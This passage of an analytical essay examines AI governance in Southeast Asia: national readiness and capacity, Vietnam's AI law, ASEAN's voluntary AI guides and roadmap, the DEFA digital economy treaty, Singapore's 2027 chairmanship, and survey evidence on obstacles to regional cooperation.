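Fong does not separate what governments prefer from what they are able to do, but the evidence allows a rough distinction. Singapore's position is a choice, since it has regulators capable of enforcing a statute, and CSIS reports that it ranked second in the world for government AI readiness, a measure of how prepared governments are to use AI. Vietnam's law is also a choice, and greater capacity does not explain it. Vietnam ranked 51st in the 2024 readiness index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, behind Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, none of which had a binding AI law. Vietnam's science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, defended the law on the principle that people must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters.

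Capacity explains more among the lower-ranked countries. CSIS put Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd for readiness. A country that lacks a strategy, a data protection law and reliable internet access probably has not chosen light regulation deliberately. But readiness ranks do not measure enforcement directly, so they cannot show whether a particular ministry could inspect a hiring tool.

Indonesia and Thailand are harder to classify. Patria's wish to avoid burdensome rules and Thailand's decision to rework its European template are policy preferences. But Indonesia's regulations have missed their expected date, and Nachiappan and Dandy Rafitrandi, in their introduction to Nachiappan's volume, attribute the country's difficulty in coordinating AI governance to fragmented institutions and limited domestic technology. A government that is struggling to finish its rules has reason to describe the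 delay as caution, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay is deliberate.

Enforcement could add to the differences between countries. Fong discusses a proposal to make data protection authorities the main AI supervisors, since they already investigate how companies use personal data. They would need new skills to examine a whole AI system and would have to work closely with consumer and competition regulators. She considers Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand better placed to do this than the rest of the region. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste would first have to put a data protection law into effect.

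## 2024 to 2026: regional AI guidance and the prospects for common rules

ASEAN took up AI later than Singapore did. Its 140-page digital plan for 2021 to 2025 does not mention AI, as Trajano pointed out in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (2025). Singapore had already published two editions of its Model Framework when the plan came out. ASEAN has since produced two voluntary guides, a roadmap and a binding agreement on the digital economy, though the agreement probably creates few firm duties on AI.

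### The ASEAN AI Guide and the roadmap

The ASEAN AI Guide of February 2024 is mainly for organisations that develop or use AI, but governments can borrow from it for their own guidance. It has seven principles. Organisations should tell people when they use AI and be able to explain its decisions (transparency), and check that it does not discriminate between groups (fairness). They should protect their systems against attack (security), make sure the systems keep working in unexpected conditions (reliability) and handle personal data properly (privacy). Somebody has to answer for the results (accountability). The remaining principle is human centricity, which Trajano explains as using AI to promote human well-being while protecting people, especially the vulnerable, from harm or exploitation.

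The practical advice covers the same ground as Singapore's Model Framework. As with the smart cities framework, the region started from a Singaporean model.

A government can accept all seven principles and still choose almost any level of regulation. Under the transparency principle, one country might accept a notice on a bank's website, while another might require the bank to register its credit-scoring system with a ministry. The guide has probably had the most influence where governments had little guidance of their own. Brunei drew on it for its national guide, and Trajano writes that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos follow it closely.

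The 2024 guide dealt with conventional AI, such as software that scores loan applications. In early 2025 ASEAN added an expanded guide for generative AI, which covers problems such as deepfakes, false answers, copyright infringement and leaks of confidential data. Its recommendations again resemble Singapore's, published less than a year earlier. ASEAN can evidently produce such guides quickly, perhaps because governments give up very little by approving them.

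The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, which runs from 2025 to 2030, accounts more for differences in state capacity. It distinguishes three levels of policy maturity so that governments can take next steps suited to their stage. This is sensible because Malaysia is preparing an AI bill while Timor-Leste has no data protection law in force. But the roadmap does not provide the staff to carry it out, and governments that stay at the lowest level face no penalty.

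### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is a treaty on digital trade and data. Negotiations began in September 2023, and officials settled the last issues at a meeting in Manila on 27–29 May 2026, according to ASEAN (2026). The members signed it in Manila on 14 November. In *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, Cepeda (2026) describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy.

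Singapore's trade ministry said that DEFA would enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027, but ratification may delay it. In *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), written in November 2025, the Japanese trade agency JETRO expected national ratifications to take until late 2027 or 2028. ASEAN's petroleum security agreement had stalled at ratification.

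ASEAN had not published the agreement's text by 15 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (蕃新聞, 2026). The Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page reports that Philippine labour groups criticised the lack of transparency and called for public consultations. Until the text is public, the best guide to what the agreement says about AI is officials' negotiating aims and their descriptions of the result.

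ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023) originally set a modest aim for AI, placing it under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", where members would set up ways for regulators to work together as technology changed. The May 2026 statement lists AI among the emerging technologies that the agreement covers but mentions no duty. Cepeda reports that DEFA establishes common rules in several areas including AI, but JETRO expected the AI provisions to consist of cooperation and shared best practice, with no binding obligations. JETRO was working from the substantially concluded deal, before the final text, so the wording could have become firmer. More likely, the treaty is binding as a whole but calls only for governments to cooperate on AI.

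Other parts of DEFA may affect AI companies more. A company that wants to train a model on customer records from several countries needs permission to move the data. JETRO expected the rules on data flows to leave governments wide exceptions for privacy, national security and other policy aims. It thought Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand would keep requiring some data to be stored domestically. It also expected DEFA to protect companies from having to disclose source code, with exceptions for national security. Depending on the wording, that protection could limit what a regulator can demand when it inspects a high-risk AI system.

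DEFA lets countries that are ready start on a project and allows others to join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, gave the example of a few countries agreeing to move data across borders in particular sectors. He said this would mean ASEAN did not have to progress at the pace of its slowest member. Writing on Fulcrum, Fong had earlier proposed a two-tier agreement because members' digital capabilities differ. The drawback is that the countries already ahead will probably gain first. Martinus found this problem in the smart cities network, where weaker cities risked becoming followers.

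Gan said the first projects could include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. Martinus had asked for consolidation in payments in 2020. Governments have less reason to connect their AI rules than their payment systems, unless companies start to complain about the cost of complying with several sets of rules.

### Singapore's chairmanship in 2027

Singapore will chair ASEAN when DEFA is due to take effect. Josephine Teo, its digital development minister, set out her plans at a conference in Jakarta on 17 June 2026. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption*, reports that a major priority is to help more small businesses use AI, which continues work done under the Philippine chairmanship. Singapore also intends to invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, make it easier to move data across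 borders, and align members' approaches to AI governance.

Teo told the audience that "ASEAN's strength has never been about being the same", which suggests that by alignment she means interoperability. She did not propose a regional AI law. She also argued against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty" in which every country tries to own its chips, models and data. She thinks countries should concentrate on being able to govern AI and choose their own technology partners.

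The governance toolkits could do the most to reduce the practical effects of divergence. If several countries accepted the same tests for bias or robustness, a company could test its product once and use the results in all of them, even if only some made testing compulsory. Shared toolkits would also extend Singapore's influence, because governments that adopted its tests would adopt some of its judgements about which risks matter. Martinus identified greater influence as one of Singapore's motives for creating the smart cities network.

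Singapore chairs ASEAN for only a year. It can finish a toolkit in that time, but persuading ten other governments to recognise the results will probably take longer.

### What regional opinion leaders see as the obstacle

The State of Southeast Asia survey, which Martinus co-wrote, gives some evidence on why regional plans stall. Lin and colleagues collected 2,008 responses online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. They used purposive sampling, selecting people for their position and knowledge rather than at random. The respondents worked in business, government, research, the media, civil society or international organisations, so the results do not represent the general public.

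One question, which was not about AI, concerned the biggest obstacle to ASEAN's effectiveness in promoting regional economic cooperation, such as trade integration and cross-border investment. From four possible answers, 30.2 per cent of respondents chose members' domestic capacity to implement and enforce ASEAN initiatives, 30.1 per cent chose gaps in economic development, 27.5 per cent chose geopolitical pressure, and 12.1 per cent chose lack of political will.

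The regional figures give each country equal weight because each has an equal say in ASEAN. Singapore had 246 respondents and Timor-Leste about 67, so one Timorese answer counts as much as about 3.7 Singaporean ones. This matters when results are close. If a single Timorese respondent had switched their answer from capacity to development gaps, development gaps would have ranked first. A recalculation from the national results shows that development gaps also rank first if every respondent counts equally.

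| Biggest obstacle | Countries weighted equally | Respondents weighted equally | Indonesia | Singapore | Timor-Leste | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic capacity | 30.2% | 29.4% | 17.8% | 25.2% | 35.8% | 31.5% |
| Development gaps | 30.1% | 30.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Geopolitical pressure | 27.5% | 27.9% | 41.9% | 26.8% | 31.3% | 22.8% |
| Lack of political will | 12.1% | 12.3% | 12.7% | 15.9% | 9.0% | 5.4% |

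The survey therefore does not establish that weak capacity is a bigger problem than unequal development. It does show that few respondents blame political will, although government officials may be reluctant to do so. Officials made up 21 per cent of the sample and 54 per cent of the Timorese respondents.

The differences between countries are larger than the difference between the top two answers. Respondents in Laos, Timor-Leste and Cambodia were the most likely to name domestic capacity, and all three countries have few AI rules in place. Indonesian respondents were the least likely to name capacity and by far the most likely to name geopolitical pressure. Indonesia's opinion leaders put more weight on outside pressure than on capacity, at least when the question is about trade, although the country's slow progress on its AI regulations might look like a capacity problem from outside.

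Lin and colleagues also asked about DEFA, as they had in the two previous years, but did not ask about AI regulation. The share of respondents who had never heard of the agreement fell from 16.8 per cent in 2024 to 5.6 per cent in 2026. In the latest survey, 44.8 per cent expected it to contribute significantly to digital capabilities and trade. Another 21 per cent expected a limited effect because standards and capabilities differ across the region, up from 17.4 per cent a year earlier. In Thailand, 36.3 per cent gave this answer. Respondents answered before negotiators had finished the text, so the results reflect confidence in ASEAN more than views of the agreement itself.

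Confidence in ASEAN is mixed. The most common complaint, from 34.7 per cent of survey respondents, was that it is slow and ineffective. In their Fulcrum commentary on the survey, Martinus and Aridati argue that ASEAN is still central to regional diplomacy but that structural limitations hold it back.

Respondents judged ASEAN's handling of the border conflict between Cambodia and Thailand less harshly than the general complaint suggests. While 38.9 per cent said ASEAN had taken active steps to mediate and 28.1 per cent said it was doing its best within its limits, only 8.4 per cent said it depended too much on the chair. But respondents could pick only one answer, so some who credited ASEAN with mediating may also have thought it relied too heavily on Malaysia, which held the chair in 2025.

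The point about structural limitations applies only partly to AI. The need for consensus, for instance, did not stop ASEAN from issuing two guides in about a year. It would be a much greater obstacle to a treaty requiring governments to ban or inspect certain AI systems, since any member could refuse.

### Voluntary guidance or binding rules

Fong considers voluntary guidance suitable for a region whose members are so unequal. A government with few specialists can adopt the principles first and add legal duties once it can enforce them. A binding regional standard would be either weak enough for the least prepared member to meet or too strict for several members to apply. Under her approach, binding data protection and cybersecurity laws would still apply to AI.

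Trajano, a research fellow at RSIS, accepts that flexible guidance was a reasonable way to begin but argues that growing risks, such as deepfakes during elections, now call for more binding rules. He thinks that technologically ready countries should go first and that Singapore should set the benchmark. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act shows that it can enforce technology law, and Trajano thinks it sets a negative example if it does not use this ability for AI. He also argues that a clear law would make legal disputes easier to settle, leave fewer gaps for bad actors and reassure investors.

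Singapore has reasons to resist common rules. Trajano acknowledges that light rules help it compete with richer economies and make it easier to form AI partnerships abroad, for example with Australia. The effect on investment is also uncertain, because some companies may prefer legal certainty while others may choose the country with fewer requirements.

Vietnam has since complicated the proposal. When Trajano wrote in September 2025, no ASEAN member had a dedicated AI law. Vietnam passed one three months later, although several of its neighbours ranked higher for AI readiness. Its law is the region's first binding benchmark, and other governments can watch how well it works before deciding whether to follow it. If Singapore now passed its own law, ASEAN would have two binding models that might not match.

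Trajano also suggests that regional harmonisation is possible because ASEAN has coordinated on technology before, through its cybersecurity cooperation strategy. That is a weak precedent for binding AI rules, since governments can share information about cyberattacks without changing their laws. Trajano and Fong reach different conclusions, but both would let better-prepared countries move first. They disagree mainly over whether those countries should already be passing AI laws.

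An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the voluntary approach as a possible stopgap that could develop in three ways. Under consolidation, ASEAN's principles would gradually become common norms. Under fragmentation, members would align separately with European, American or Chinese models. Under hybridisation, they would combine ASEAN's framework with foreign approaches.

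According to the article, consolidation would require a regional review of how members apply the principles, an AI office in every country, money and technical help for weaker members, and compatibility with international standards. Compatibility matters most to small companies, which make up about 97 per cent of businesses in ASEAN and can least afford to comply with several systems. The review would be hard to arrange, since Lin, Martinus and Fong found the ASEAN Secretariat poorly equipped to monitor members.

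Hybridisation most closely matches what governments are doing now. Vietnam and Thailand have both adapted European ideas. In January 2026 Japan's digital minister and his ASEAN counterparts also agreed to cooperate on new AI models and on preparing related laws, according to Bernama's *Japan, ASEAN Agree To Cooperate On AI Development* (2026). None of these governments has simply joined a foreign camp, as the fragmentation scenario would require.

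This mixture could still leave companies with eleven sets of rules. A few governments could reduce the burden by recognising one another's tests and paperwork, much as DEFA lets willing members start projects without the rest. The company with the hiring tool might then use one bias test in both Singapore and Vietnam. Vietnam's science ministry would first have to accept that the test met Vietnam's legal requirements. Singapore could offer technical help but could not force the ministry to agree.
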